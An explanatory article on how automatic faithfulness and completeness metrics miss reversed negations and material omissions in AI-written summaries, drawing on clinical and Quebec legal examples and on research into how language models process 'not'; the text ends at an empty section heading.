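# Reversed and missing statements in AI-written summaries: what faithfulness metrics fail to catch

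## What faithfulness scores measure, and two kinds of error they can miss

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, now write summaries of medical consultations, clinical trials, legal clauses and news articles. These summaries are fluent but not always correct, and checking them by hand takes time and money. For *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) hired freelancers to check short AI-written biographies against Wikipedia, at a cost of four dollars per biography. Researchers have therefore built automatic metrics, programs that take in a summary and return a score. Many of them measure faithfulness, or factual consistency, which is whether the summary keeps to what its source establishes.

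Such a check can miss two kinds of error. A polarity error affirms what the source denies, denies what it affirms, swaps a duty for a permission, or reverses a direction. For example, a summary might say "She should take ibuprofen" when the doctor wrote that she should not. An omission is a fact that the source establishes and the summary leaves out. Every summary leaves things out, so an omission is a fault only when it is material, meaning that a reader would decide differently without the fact.

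### Claims, faithfulness and completeness

The source is the text that the summary condenses, such as a transcript, a statute or a research paper. A claim is the smallest unit that a checker can accept or reject. Min and colleagues call it an atomic fact, "a short sentence conveying one piece of information". Whole sentences are too coarse to accept or reject as a unit. In the biographies ChatGPT wrote for that study, sentences averaged 4.4 atomic facts, and 40% mixed facts that Wikipedia supported with facts it did not.

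Faithfulness is then a simple fraction:

$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{\text{claims in the summary that the source supports}}{\text{all claims in the summary}}$$

A summary can be true without being supported by its source document. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) counts a summary as accurate but inconsistent if it adds correct background that the document lacks. *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (2026) applies the same standard to hospital discharge summaries. The record has to support a statement directly, and clinical plausibility does not count.

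Completeness runs the other way, from the source to the summary. Give each source fact $i$ a weight $w_i$ for its importance, and let $c_i$ be 1 if the summary states the fact and 0 if it does not:

$$\text{Completeness} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, c_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

With equal weights this is a simple count, which is how *FineSurE* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2024) computes it. In its example, only one of a summary's three sentences is correct, but the summary covers three of the four key facts in its source, so it scores 33% on faithfulness and 75% on completeness. It is also easy to produce a summary with high faithfulness and low completeness. Min and colleagues point out that a model that writes fewer facts may score higher on their metric, and *LOOMSUM* (2026), a study of summaries of long reports with tables, notes the same about short or conservative summaries.

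Completeness is the harder of the two to measure, because someone has to list the source's facts and decide how much each one matters. *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026) had several models extract claims from the same articles. Gemma-27b listed about 14 per article and GPT-4o about 22. A shorter list of broader claims can give the same summary a higher completeness score. Judgments of importance also vary. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had two leading models grade the importance of the same clinical details. The models' agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.177, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. With a written rubric, agreement was 0.662, though for a different pair of models and a different set of details. A completeness score therefore means little unless the reader knows who chose the facts and weights behind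 it.

### Ten facts and five claims

In an invented example, a discharge letter contains ten facts. Each has a weight from 1, for a detail few readers would miss if it were left out, to 3, for one that is dangerous to omit.

| Fact in the source | Weight | In the summary |
|---|---|---|
| She is 71 years old. | 1 | no |
| She spent four days in hospital with pneumonia. | 2 | yes |
| She is allergic to penicillin. | 3 | yes |
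| Doctors treated her with doxycycline, an antibiotic. | 2 | no |
| Her temperature was normal by the third day. | 1 | no |
| She should not take ibuprofen. | 3 | yes |
| She should keep taking apixaban, a blood thinner, unless she bleeds. | 3 | yes |
| Her chest X-ray showed no evidence of a tumour. | 2 | no |
| She needs another chest X-ray in six weeks. | 2 | yes |
| She lives with her daughter. | 1 | no |

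The summary consists of the five sentences marked "yes", word for word. The source supports all five, so faithfulness is 5/5, or 1.0. The weights add up to 20, and the facts in the summary account for 13 of that total, so completeness is 13/20, or 0.65.

If the summary leaves out the sentence about ibuprofen, a painkiller that raises the risk of bleeding in someone on a blood thinner, four claims remain and the source supports all of them. Faithfulness stays at 1.0 (4/4), while completeness falls to 0.50 (10/20). If the summary instead keeps the sentence but drops the "not", so that it reads "She should take ibuprofen", the source supports only four of the five claims, and faithfulness should fall to 0.8. Completeness is again 0.50, because the summary no longer states that she should not take ibuprofen.

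Faithfulness metrics can miss these two errors for different reasons. A polarity error is a faithfulness error, so a metric that misses it is not sensitive enough to what it is meant to measure. An omission is not a faithfulness error, so even a perfect metric would correctly return 1.0 for the summary without the ibuprofen warning, because nothing in the remaining text is wrong. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) explain in *COVERAGE-TRACE* that a checker can compare a false claim with the source, but an omission leaves no text to compare.

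Even a score of 0.8 may be too high for the reversed summary. The formula gives every claim the same weight, an assumption that Min and colleagues state for their own formula, so advice that could cause a haemorrhage lowers the score as much as a wrong age does.

### How metrics estimate the score

The score of 0.8 also assumes a checker that makes no mistakes. Real metrics approximate such a checker or measure something else as a proxy. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) sort the metrics built for this purpose into four groups: question answering, entailment, specially trained models and prompted language models. Two older kinds of metric, which measure how similar texts are, are still widely used.

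The oldest kind of score measures word overlap. *ROUGE* (Lin, 2004) compares a machine's summary with one or more summaries written by people and counts the words, word sequences and word pairs they share. In its simplest form, the score is the share of the human summary's words that also appear in the machine's, from 0 to 1. The calculation does not use the source, so a high score does not show that a summary is faithful, as *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* (Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala, 2026) observes.

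Suppose the human reference for the discharge letter is the intact five-sentence summary, which has 37 words, and that each word can match only once. Dropping "not" leaves 36 matches out of 37, a score of 0.97. Deleting the whole ibuprofen sentence leaves 32, a score of 0.86. Word overlap detects this omission because the reference happens to contain the missing sentence. But the omission lowers the score five times as much as dropping "not", which makes the summary recommend ibuprofen.

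Embedding similarity replaces exact matching with something softer. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, again compare a candidate text with a reference, but a language model first turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector that depends on the words around it. Each token then pairs up with the most similar token in the other text. Let $u_1, \dots, u_m$ be the vectors of the reference's $m$ tokens and $v_1, \dots, v_n$ those of the candidate's $n$ tokens, and measure the similarity of two vectors by the cosine of the angle between them. The average over the reference's tokens gives a recall score:

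$$\text{Recall} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\,\max_{1 \le j \le n}\,\cos(u_i, v_j)$$

The average over the candidate's tokens gives precision, and the usual score combines precision and recall. Because the vectors depend on context, "take" after "should not" differs a little from "take" after "should", so a reversal does affect the score. But the effect is small because the score averages over all tokens, and nearly every other token has a close match. *LexFlip* (Baral, 2026) found that reversing the meaning of clauses of Quebec law lowered scores by only 2% to 4% of the working range of such metrics.

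Entailment checkers come much closer to the definition of faithfulness. They build on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither (the "neutral" class). SummaC splits the source and the summary into sentences and computes an entailment probability for every pair of source and summary sentences. Its simpler version takes the highest probability for each summary sentence and averages them. Laban and colleagues give the example of a three-sentence summary whose highest probabilities are 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04. The summary scores 0.67, but it would score 0.985 without the third sentence.

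In that case the score should rise, since the third sentence was an error. But removing any sentence that scores below the average raises the average, whether or not the sentence is wrong, and a sentence may score below it merely because it condenses several parts of the source at once. A correct and important warning can therefore be the lowest-scoring sentence in a summary, and a system that edits to raise the score could do so by cutting it.

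AlignScore and MiniCheck belong to Ramprasad and Wallace's group of specially trained models, but they do the same job. According to *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024), AlignScore splits the source into chunks of roughly 350 tokens, scores each summary sentence against every chunk, keeps the best score for each sentence and averages them. *MiniCheck* (2024) takes a document and a single claim and returns 1 for supported or 0 for unsupported. Its main model is small, at 770 million parameters, and matched GPT-4's accuracy on the developers' benchmark at about a four-hundredth of the cost. *PrefixNLI* (2025) scores a whole summary by the proportion of its sentences that MiniCheck accepts. *Faithful by Design* (2026) does much the same for summaries of clinical trials with another checker, counting the sentences whose entailment probability is above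 0.5. Both apply the faithfulness formula to sentences instead of claims.

MiniCheck merges "contradiction" and "neutral" into one class because contradictions were rare in its benchmark. The formula needs only this merged label, but the resulting score doesn't distinguish a reversed statement from an unsupported addition. A summary that recommends the forbidden drug gets the same score as one that adds an unsupported remark about the hospital food, since each loses one claim in five.

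Question-answering metrics are less direct. *QuestEval* (Scialom, Dray and colleagues, 2021) uses a model to generate questions from both the source and the summary. To measure faithfulness, it answers the summary's questions from the source and compares the answers. To measure completeness, it answers the source's questions from the summary, weighting each question by how likely a human summary would be to answer it. It combines the two scores into one number, so a low result does not show which of the two was low.

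The completeness half credits a question if the summary appears to contain an answer, even a wrong one, which its designers acknowledge as a weakness. The questions are also built around names and nouns. If the source prompts the question "What should she not take?", the expected answer is "ibuprofen", and the summary that recommends ibuprofen may well still supply that answer. Completeness could then stay at 0.65 when it should be 0.50 under the definition.

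The last family is the AI judge, a language model instructed to grade another model's output. In *Averaging Bias* (2026), the judge receives the source and one summary sentence. It must accept only what the source directly supports or trivially entails, reject when in doubt, and return a 1 or a 0. Other judges score the whole text, such as the one in *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026), which gives separate scores from 0 to 5 for faithfulness, coverage, clarity and conciseness. Judges are flexible, but *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) lists concerns including their sensitivity to prompt wording and the circularity that arises when a judge shares the biases of the model it grades. A prompt can also ask the judge whether anything is missing, but Fox and colleagues found that judges do little better than chance at this on clinical notes.

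Several of these tools can measure completeness if they are used in reverse, to check whether the summary contains the claims it should. *TracSum* (2025), a benchmark for medical summaries, splits a reference summary into single claims and uses an entailment model to test whether the machine's summary entails each one. This approach requires someone to supply the expected claims first.

### Cases that are hard to classify

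Checking entailment in both directions also helps to classify the awkward cases. Baral compares the original clause with the rewritten one. The rewrite has added something unsupported if the original does not entail it, and has lost something if it does not entail the original. The test suits a single fact and its matching claim better than a whole summary, which leaves out information by design and so does not entail its source.

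Baral classifies a dropped "not" as a polarity edit rather than an omission, because the sentence that remains contradicts the source. If "She should not take ibuprofen" becomes "She should take ibuprofen", neither sentence entails the other.

The dropped "unless" is harder to classify, and researchers do not agree on how to do it. Karkehabadi and colleagues treat missing conditions and qualifications as omissions, and 24 of the 80 facts in their test set are qualifications. The rubric in *The Partial Testimony of Logs* likewise puts "key qualifiers" under coverage, not faithfulness. Yet "She should keep taking apixaban" does not follow from a letter that makes an exception for bleeding. By the definition of faithfulness, it is an unsupported claim and therefore a commission error, meaning content that a summary adds or alters without support. A careful evaluation would record both the unsupported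 claim and the missing qualifier.

A faithfulness score can depend on how the metric divides the source. If the list of facts has "She should keep taking apixaban" and "She should stop if she bleeds" as two entries, the summary's sentence matches the first perfectly, the second becomes an ordinary omission, and faithfulness returns to 1.0. The same can happen without a list if the doctor wrote the exception as a separate sentence, because SummaC keeps only the best match for each summary sentence.

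Leaving out the ibuprofen warning altogether is a clearer case, though it can do as much harm as reversing the warning. A patient with a headache reads the summary, finds nothing against ibuprofen and takes some. She has inferred that ibuprofen is allowed, but the summary doesn't say so, which makes this a material omission and not a polarity error. It would become a faithfulness error if the summary said that she had no restrictions on painkillers, or listed only penicillin under "all medicines to avoid", because the summary would then contain a false claim that covers ibuprofen, which a checker could reject.

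In the fourth case, a summary can be wrong without omitting anything. The letter says that the X-ray showed no evidence of a tumour, and the summary says "The X-ray showed that she has no tumour". This turns a failure to find a tumour into a finding that there is none. It differs from a polarity error because the source leaves open whether she has a tumour, so an entailment checker should return "neutral". The summary changes the degree of certainty, which makes the error an altered qualifier and a commission error. Fox and colleagues found a similar error, which they call hardened uncertainty, when they audited clinician-written notes against transcripts of the same consultations. In their example, "i think you've got a little contusion" becomes a definite diagnosis. The rule that plausibility is not support matters most here, since a doctor who glanced at a clear X-ray might well find the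 stronger sentence reasonable.

Some omissions are good summarising. A summary for the patient's family doctor can leave out her temperature on the third day, and Fox and colleagues grant that a concise clinical note may legitimately omit facts from the consultation. A measure that rewards keeping every fact wrongly penalises such omissions. *Focus On Facts* (2026) trained a text-similarity model to reward near-complete retention of facts, and on news summaries its scores almost stopped tracking experts' ratings of consistency. The completeness formula addresses this with weights, so a summary loses one point in twenty for omitting the temperature and three for omitting the ibuprofen warning. But someone has to choose the weights, and Scialom and colleagues observe that the buyer and the seller may look for different things in the same contract. The table above gives a weight of 1 to the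 fact that the patient lives with her daughter, yet this may be the most important line in the letter for a social worker deciding whether she needs care at home.

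## How language models answer questions that contain "not"

The correct summary of the discharge letter differs from the one that recommends ibuprofen by a single "not". Researchers have studied for years how language models handle that word, but mostly in questions and unfinished sentences rather than in summaries.

Two 2020 papers, Ettinger's *What BERT Is Not* and Kassner and Schütze's *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, tested models of the BERT type, which fill in a missing word. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (Yanaka and Yamamoto, 2026) cites both as evidence that such models were insensitive to negation. Truong and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-Neo, GPT-3 and InstructGPT on six negation benchmarks. According to Hasan, Greff and Grissom's summary of the results in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference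 over Probability Operators* (2026), larger models were no better at noticing a negation, and sometimes worse, unless their developers had also trained them to follow instructions.

### Repeating the answer that "not" rules out

Instruction training is now standard, but models still make a related mistake. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked models pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of India?" and "What is not the capital of India?". Any city except New Delhi would be a correct answer to the second question, but the models often answered "New Delhi" to both.

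The questions come from six existing benchmarks: two on general facts, two that require reasoning over supporting documents, and two on images. Fixed grammatical rules added "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" to each question. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, then rejected 17% of the 126,756 question pairs, mostly because "never" had added a meaning about time, leaving 105,048. About half of those were used in the final tests.

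The table shows how often each model answered the original question correctly and, among those cases, how often it gave the same answer to the negated question.

| Model | Original question correct | Same answer under negation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39% | 71% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 33% | 61% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 32% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 42% | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52% | 52% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47% | 47% |
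| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54% | 40% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 45% | 37% |

The figures for Llama and OLMo exclude the image questions, which those models cannot process. Larger models do better within the Gemma family, where the rate falls from 61% to 37%. When a model changed its answer, the new answer was nearly always of the right kind, such as a city for a question about a capital.

Across the six open models, the more confident a model was in its original answer, the more often it repeated that answer when the question was negated, although the strength of this link varied between models. Models also had favourite answers, which they gave to many negated questions of the same type. In 42 of the 44 combinations of model and benchmark that Yoon and colleagues could compare, a model was more likely to repeat its original answer if that answer was also a favourite.

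The rates need careful reading, partly because Yoon and colleagues do not state a reasoning setting for any of the eight models, so it is unclear whether a model that worked through the question step by step would still repeat itself. The questions are also strange, and the filtering instructions told GPT-5.6 Luna to check their grammar but ignore whether anyone would naturally ask them. A model given "What is not the capital of Spain?" may treat the "not" as a mistake and answer the question without it, which the benchmark also counts as a failure. The scoring looks sound, even though GPT-5.6 Luna judged the answers, including its own. In a check on Gemma's answers, it agreed with the human majority on 98% of decisions about repetition.

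### What happens inside the model

A language model processes text in layers. In each layer, components called attention heads move information between words, and groups of artificial neurons then transform the information at each position. The model predicts the next word from the result at the last position. To find out which components affect how the model handles "not", researchers run a question with and without the word, swap one component's output between the two runs, and see whether the answer changes.

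Yoon and colleagues did most of this work on Gemma 3 12B, using cases where the model had handled the negation correctly. Their account runs as follows for "What is not the capital of Spain?":

1. In layers 8 to 11, the "not" changes how the model represents the words that set the type of answer, "the capital of". It has almost no direct effect on the last position.
2. Around layers 22 to 25, this information reaches the last position and shifts the state there in much the same direction whatever the question is about. The researchers call this shift the negation signal. When they subtracted it at layer 24, the model went back to its original answer in 42% of cases, compared with 5% without the change.
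3. In later layers, heads that had retrieved "Madrid" put less weight on the word "Spain", which suppresses the original answer. Other heads strengthen the general category, so that the model still looks for a city.
4. Certain neurons promote particular candidates within that category, such as "Paris". They tend to favour similar candidates even when the original answer differs.

In this account, the model makes "Madrid" less likely and a default answer more likely, without ever using "Madrid" to work out what to exclude. This usually works, but it fails if the suppression is too weak or if the default is itself the answer to avoid.

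The failures are partly consistent with this explanation. One of the heads that retrieve the original answer reduced its weight on words like "Spain" from 36% to 9% in successful cases, but only from 38% to 17% in failed ones. When the researchers strengthened both the suppression and the push towards alternatives in 606 failed cases, the model still repeated its original answer in 58% of them, so these components cannot fully explain the failures. Another test did not find that the heads supported the original answer more strongly in failed cases, which leaves the link with confidence unexplained. The negation signal is also less clear in other models. Subtracting it from Llama 3.1 8B at the same layer had essentially no effect.

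Still, the diagnosis led to a training method that works. Let $z(x)$ be the scores that the model gives to every possible first token of its answer to question $x$, and let $x^{\text{neg}}$ be the negated question. The training target exaggerates the change that the negation already causes:

$$\tilde{z} = z(x) + \beta\,\big[z(x^{\text{neg}}) - z(x)\big], \qquad \beta \ge 1$$

The method raises $\beta$, up to a cap, until another token leads the original answer by at least as much as the original answer had led, so more confident answers need a larger correction. After this training on one of the six benchmarks, Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 97% of cases on that benchmark, up from 58%, and in 85% on the other five, up from 47%. Its general abilities barely changed. Ordinary training on example answers achieved similar rates, but mostly by teaching the model to repeat the same few answers.

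Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, reach a different conclusion. They used 648 pairs of unfinished sentences, such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", and checked whether a model gave the right ending a higher score than the wrong one. Guessing would be right half the time. Six open models were right on 92% to 97% of the sentences without negation, but on 45% to 58% of those with it. In at least 95% of pairs, the negation moved the scores in the right direction, but often not far enough to change which ending scored higher.

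Zhou and colleagues argue that the negation mechanism itself works. Early layers carry the "not" to the word it negates, and middle layers build a representation of the whole phrase. "Not a gas" becomes something close to "solid", and "not in Asia" something close to "America". The researchers found traces of such constructed meanings in more than 80% of examples, and of suppression in more than 30%. Later attention heads then override the correct result by promoting words that commonly go with "amphibian", such as "frog". When the researchers stopped the late heads from drawing on earlier words, accuracy on negated sentences rose to between 64% and 69% at the best of the layers they tried, which still left about a third of the answers wrong.

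In both accounts, the model registers the "not" but fails to act on it. They differ on whether the correction is too weak from the start or something else overrides it later, and both could be true. The prompts may explain part of the difference, since "not a gas" has an obvious opposite for the model to build and "not the capital of Spain" does not. Such findings can also depend on the test sentences. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026) traced negation in that small 2019 model to a few attention heads in layers 4 to 6. Switching them off weakened the model's response to negation on the researchers' own sentences but slightly strengthened it on an outside benchmark. None of these experiments examined the internals of Claude Sonnet 5 or GPT-5.6 Luna, whose mechanisms may differ.

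### The form of the negation, and what it covers

Models' test scores differ greatly depending on whether a question expresses negation as a prefix or as a separate word. Hasan and colleagues gave 29 models short inferences about probability. A prompt might say that Savir must be at the party and then ask whether it is incorrect that Savir will probably be there. The answer is "no", and it should stay the same when "not correct" replaces "incorrect". On average the models were right 52% of the time with "incorrect" and "invalid", and 34% of the time with "not correct" and "not valid". Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 79% to 18%, and Claude Opus 4.7 from 78% to 21%.

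These drops probably have more to do with English usage than with the models. Hasan and colleagues point out that "Is it not correct that...?" can invite agreement. A doctor who asks "Is it not correct that she is allergic to penicillin?" expects a "yes" if she is. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered "yes" to 85% of the "not" questions, which is consistent with having learned this convention. The researchers also switched off step-by-step reasoning wherever a model allowed it. The result is a warning for anyone who builds a negation benchmark, but it has little bearing on how models handle a source that plainly states that a patient should not take a drug.

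In plain statements, a different difficulty is scope, the part of a sentence that a negation covers. In "She should not take ibuprofen or aspirin", the "not" covers both drugs, so a summary that splits the sentence in two needs a "not" in each half. Yanaka and Yamamoto tested whether two small models, GPT-J-6B and Qwen3-4B, could identify the scope in sentences from a corpus of reviews after seeing ten worked examples. Qwen3-4B, the better of the two, was right 76% of the time when it had to copy out the words in the scope, 70% when it had to put brackets around them, 33% when it had to name only the last word, and 0% when it had to mark every token with a 0 or a 1. A simple baseline scored about 56%.

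Yanaka and Yamamoto were looking for systematicity, the ability to apply what one knows about some sentences to any other sentence with the same structure. A model that understood scope systematically should do about equally well in every answer format. The zero may exaggerate the problem, since producing a string of digits of the right length is a separate skill, but the gap between copying the words and naming the last one is harder to explain. The researchers also extracted a model's internal representation of each task from the worked examples and inserted it while the model read a new sentence without examples. This reproduced 80% to 90% of the answers the model had got right with examples when the task was to find the negation word, but at most about half when the task was to identify its scope. These models seem to have a reusable procedure for finding a "not", but much less of one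 for working out what it applies to.

### Judging what someone "should not" do

The revised version of Elkins and Chun's audit, *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026), supports a much weaker claim than the one Hasan and colleagues attribute to the audit. Hasan and colleagues cite it as finding that open models approve of forbidden actions in 77% of cases when the sentence has a plain "not", and in 100% when the negation is more complex.

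Sixteen models responded to 14 moral dilemmas. In one, a repairman cannot afford surgery for his daughter and could easily rob a store. The model then read either "He should rob the store" or "He should not rob the store" and had to agree or disagree. Disagreement with "should not" counted as an endorsement of the robbery. Across all 14 dilemmas, four small open models disagreed with 76% of the "should" proposals and 77% of the "should not" proposals. They mostly disagreed with whatever they read, but the scoring rule makes this look like a jump in endorsement from 24% to 77%. The 100% figure comes from a more complicated wording, "not save his daughter if it means he must rob the store", which changes more than the negation.

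Elkins and Chun found the weakness in the rule themselves. Two people read 198 responses in full and judged that 39 of the 102 that the rule had counted as endorsements were not endorsements. By the human coding, models supported the action in 34% of responses to "should" and 26% of responses to "should not". The small models do seem to ignore the "not", but they do not support most of the proposed actions. The sentences were opinions to judge rather than prohibitions, and Elkins and Chun say that their study does not test whether models follow instructions. It therefore offers no direct evidence about agents that lose a prohibition while they work.

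In their audit, Elkins and Chun measured how much a model's apparent endorsement varied across four wordings of the same dilemma, on a scale from 0 to 1. Grok 4.1 scored 0.47 without reasoning and 0.20 with it. If reasoning helps as much with factual questions, the repetition rates for GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 in the question-answering study could depend heavily on whether the models used reasoning, which the study doesn't report.

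### What carries over to summaries

Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol made no errors in another test of negation when the prompt named the convention for interpreting "not". Three open models scored between 31% and 74%, depending on the model and the convention. *Not What You Meant* (Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues, 2026) tested the models on sets of logical rules whose conclusions depend on that convention. For example, suppose that A is true if B is not true, and B is true if A is not true. The rules allow either A or B to be true, but not both. Under one convention A holds because it is true in at least one of these two cases. Under another it does not hold because it is false in one of them, and under a third its status is undefined.

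The model that repeated its answer to 40% of negated questions made no mistakes with much harder uses of "not". In the harder test, the prompt contained all the rules and defined "not", and the model wrote out its reasoning. Summarising falls between these two cases, because the prompt contains the source but usually no instruction to watch for negations.

The closest experiment to checking a summary against its source comes from Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026), in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*. A model reads one or more statements, such as "John did not visit PlaceA", and then decides whether a claim, such as "John visited PlaceA", must be true, must be false or is impossible to determine. The researchers propose that models solve this in two steps, which they write as a product:

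$$r = m \cdot p_s \cdot p_c$$

Here $m$ is 1 if the statement and the claim describe the same event and 0 otherwise. The polarities of the statement and the claim, $p_s$ and $p_c$, are $+1$ for an affirmation and $-1$ for a denial. The result $r$ is $+1$ if the claim is true, $-1$ if it is false and 0 if its truth is unknown. In the example, $r = 1 \cdot (-1) \cdot 1 = -1$, so the claim is false.

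Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini, behaved largely as the formula predicts. With three statements to choose from, they were right 99% and 89% of the time, respectively. On a selection of more natural sentence pairs, their accuracy fell to 80% and 55%. Four of the seven models the researchers first tried scored below 60% when the statement and the claim described different events. Entailment checkers and AI judges have to make the same comparison to find a reversed claim in a summary, and ordinary prose is evidently harder for them than simple sentences like "John did not visit PlaceA".

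A model can summarise "She should not take ibuprofen" by copying the sentence, but to answer "What is not the capital of Spain?" it has to reject a well-known answer and come up with a new one. The repetition rates of 37% to 71% therefore don't show how often summaries reverse their sources, which none of these experiments measured. Having the source does not fully prevent errors, though. On the two benchmarks that supplied documents, Claude Sonnet 5 still repeated its original answer in 33% and 65% of the cases it had first got right.

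Competition inside the model between the negation and a familiar association may well carry over to summarisation. If so, a summariser should be most likely to drop a "not" where the source denies what is usually true, such as when a letter says that a patient with pneumonia should not have antibiotics. A direct test would put expected and unexpected negations into otherwise identical documents and count how many of each survive in the summaries.

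The mechanisms may also cause a second kind of mistake. A model that turns "not a gas" into "solid" might turn "She was not discharged home" into "She was discharged to a care home". The summary would still imply that she did not go home, but it would add a destination that the source never mentions. Because this is an unsupported claim rather than a polarity error, a search for missing "not"s would not find it.

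## A legal test in which "must" becomes "may"

An automatic metric may be the only check on a summary that reverses its source before someone relies on it. In law, such a reversal can be costly. *JUDGEBERT* (Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues, 2025) cites the case of Air Canada, which a tribunal held responsible in 2024 after its chatbot misled a passenger about bereavement fares. To test whether metrics react to reversals, Baral took sentences from two Quebec statutes, the Automobile Insurance Act and the Highway Safety Code, and changed the legal effect of each with one small edit. The test, LexFlip, has 373 pairs of original and edited sentences.

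The most common edit swaps *doit* ("must") and *peut* ("may"). Under section 51 of Quebec's *Interpretation Act* (Éditeur officiel du Québec, 2016), "must" imposes a duty and "may" leaves a choice. The two versions in a pair share 93% of their words on average, and always at least 75%. Baral filtered out edits that broke French grammar, because the errors could otherwise affect a metric's score instead of the change in the law.

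Six families of edits make up 310 of the pairs. The English examples here are invented, and the counts cover the main rules in each family.

| Family | Change in the French | Example | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modality | *doit* ↔ *peut* | The driver must / may report the accident. | 193 |
| Scope | *tous les* → *certains* | The policy covers all / some passengers. | 42 |
| Polarity | drops *ne … pas* | The policy does not cover / covers theft. | 21 |
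| Amount | multiplies by ten | The fine is $300 / $3,000. | 21 |
| Party | *l'assuré* ↔ *l'assureur* | The insured / insurer pays for towing. | 14 |
| Time | *avant* ↔ *après* | File the claim before / after the repairs. | 9 |

Most of the other 63 pairs swap "and" with "or". More than half of LexFlip's pairs concern "must" and "may", and only 21 lose a negation, so its averages depend far more on duties and permissions than on a missing "not".

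No lawyer rated the edited sentences. Baral labels them as legally different from the originals by definition, which is reasonable for "must" and "may" but less reliable than an expert's judgment. *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025), a benchmark of altered legal texts, had human experts review its edits for legal relevance and strength of contradiction. LexFlip's edits also follow 12 fixed rules, so a developer could train a metric to catch them without improving it in any other way.

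### Two checks that word overlap can pass

Researchers who build metrics of this kind often check that a sentence paired with itself gets the highest score and a sentence paired with an unrelated one gets the lowest. Beauchemin and colleagues set the passing threshold at 99% or more for identical pairs and 1% or less for unrelated ones. Of the metrics they tried, only a version of their own JUDGEBERT that had been trained on examples of such pairs passed both checks.

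Baral objects that the checks change word overlap and meaning at the same time. Identical sentences share all their words and meaning, and unrelated sentences share little of either, so a program that only counts shared words ranks the pairs correctly. It would need another rule to meet the strict 1% limit, such as rounding low overlaps down to zero, but it would still give "must" and "may" almost the same score.

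Such pairs can also make a metric look much better than it is. When Beauchemin and colleagues added 594 identical and unrelated pairs to their 297 human-rated ones, BERTScore's correlation with the ratings rose from 0.46 to 0.94, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlation for SBERT, which compares whole-sentence embeddings, rose from 0.13 to 0.92.

### How far each score falls

LexFlip keeps the words nearly constant and changes the legal effect. Let $m(s,t)$ be a metric's score for sentences $s$ and $t$. If $s$ is the original, $s'$ the edited version and $u$ an unrelated sentence from the same statutes, then

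$$\text{Margin} = \frac{m(s,s) - m(s,s')}{m(s,s) - m(s,u)}$$

with each score averaged over the whole set. A margin of 0 means that the metric scores the edited sentence like an exact copy, and a margin of 1 means that it scores it like an unrelated sentence. Dividing by the metric's own range makes the comparison fair to metrics that use only the top part of their scale.

The table gives average scores for some of the 13 scorers Baral tested. The last column shows the share of pairs in which the edited sentence scored below the exact copy.

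| Scorer | Exact copy | Edited | Unrelated | Margin | Ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way entailment | 0.784 | 0.265 | 0.010 | 0.670 | 93% |
| One-way entailment (original to edited) | 0.784 | 0.469 | 0.043 | 0.424 | 78% |
| AI judge | 1.000 | 0.632 | 0.006 | 0.370 | 86% |
| Word overlap | 1.000 | 0.928 | 0.089 | 0.079 | 99% |
| LaBSE (sentence embeddings) | 1.000 | 0.972 | 0.292 | 0.039 | 100% |
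| BERTScore (CamemBERTv2) | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.193 | 0.022 | 100% |
| Length difference | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.718 | 0.011 | 11% |

The margins for BERTScore, the AI judge and two-way entailment work out as follows:

$$\frac{1.000-0.982}{1.000-0.193} = \frac{0.018}{0.807} \approx 0.022$$

$$\frac{1.000-0.632}{1.000-0.006} = \frac{0.368}{0.994} \approx 0.370$$

$$\frac{0.784-0.265}{0.784-0.010} = \frac{0.519}{0.774} \approx 0.67$$

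All seven embedding and BERTScore metrics have margins between 0.022 and 0.039. Plain word overlap has a margin of 0.079, about twice the largest of these.

These seven metrics also rank every pair correctly, but rejecting any score slightly below 1 would reject faithful rewording too, which often lowers the score by more than a reversal does. In a long sentence about university grants from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" produced a similarity of 0.96, while negating the sentence produced 0.98. In *Focus On Facts*, a standard embedding model gave near-copies with one false fact an average score of 0.99 and faithful rewrites 0.83. It scored the false version higher in 99.6% of 8,327 cases. The rewrites were about five times as long as the originals, which widens the gap, but the false copies also scored higher on average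 in the quarter of cases where the rewrites were expanded least.

The drop in score doesn't reflect how serious the mistake is, either. *SITAR* (2026), a study of errors in speech transcripts, deleted one "not" from each of four examples, and BERTScore stayed between 0.95 and 0.99. The score fell slightly less when the deletion reversed whether someone would attend a meeting than when it reversed whether they were free for lunch. Search tools built on embeddings have a similar weakness. *Coverage Under Contradiction* (2026) found that two such tools ranked an original document above its negated version in only 49% to 61% of cases, where chance is 50%.

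### Why two-way entailment reacts most

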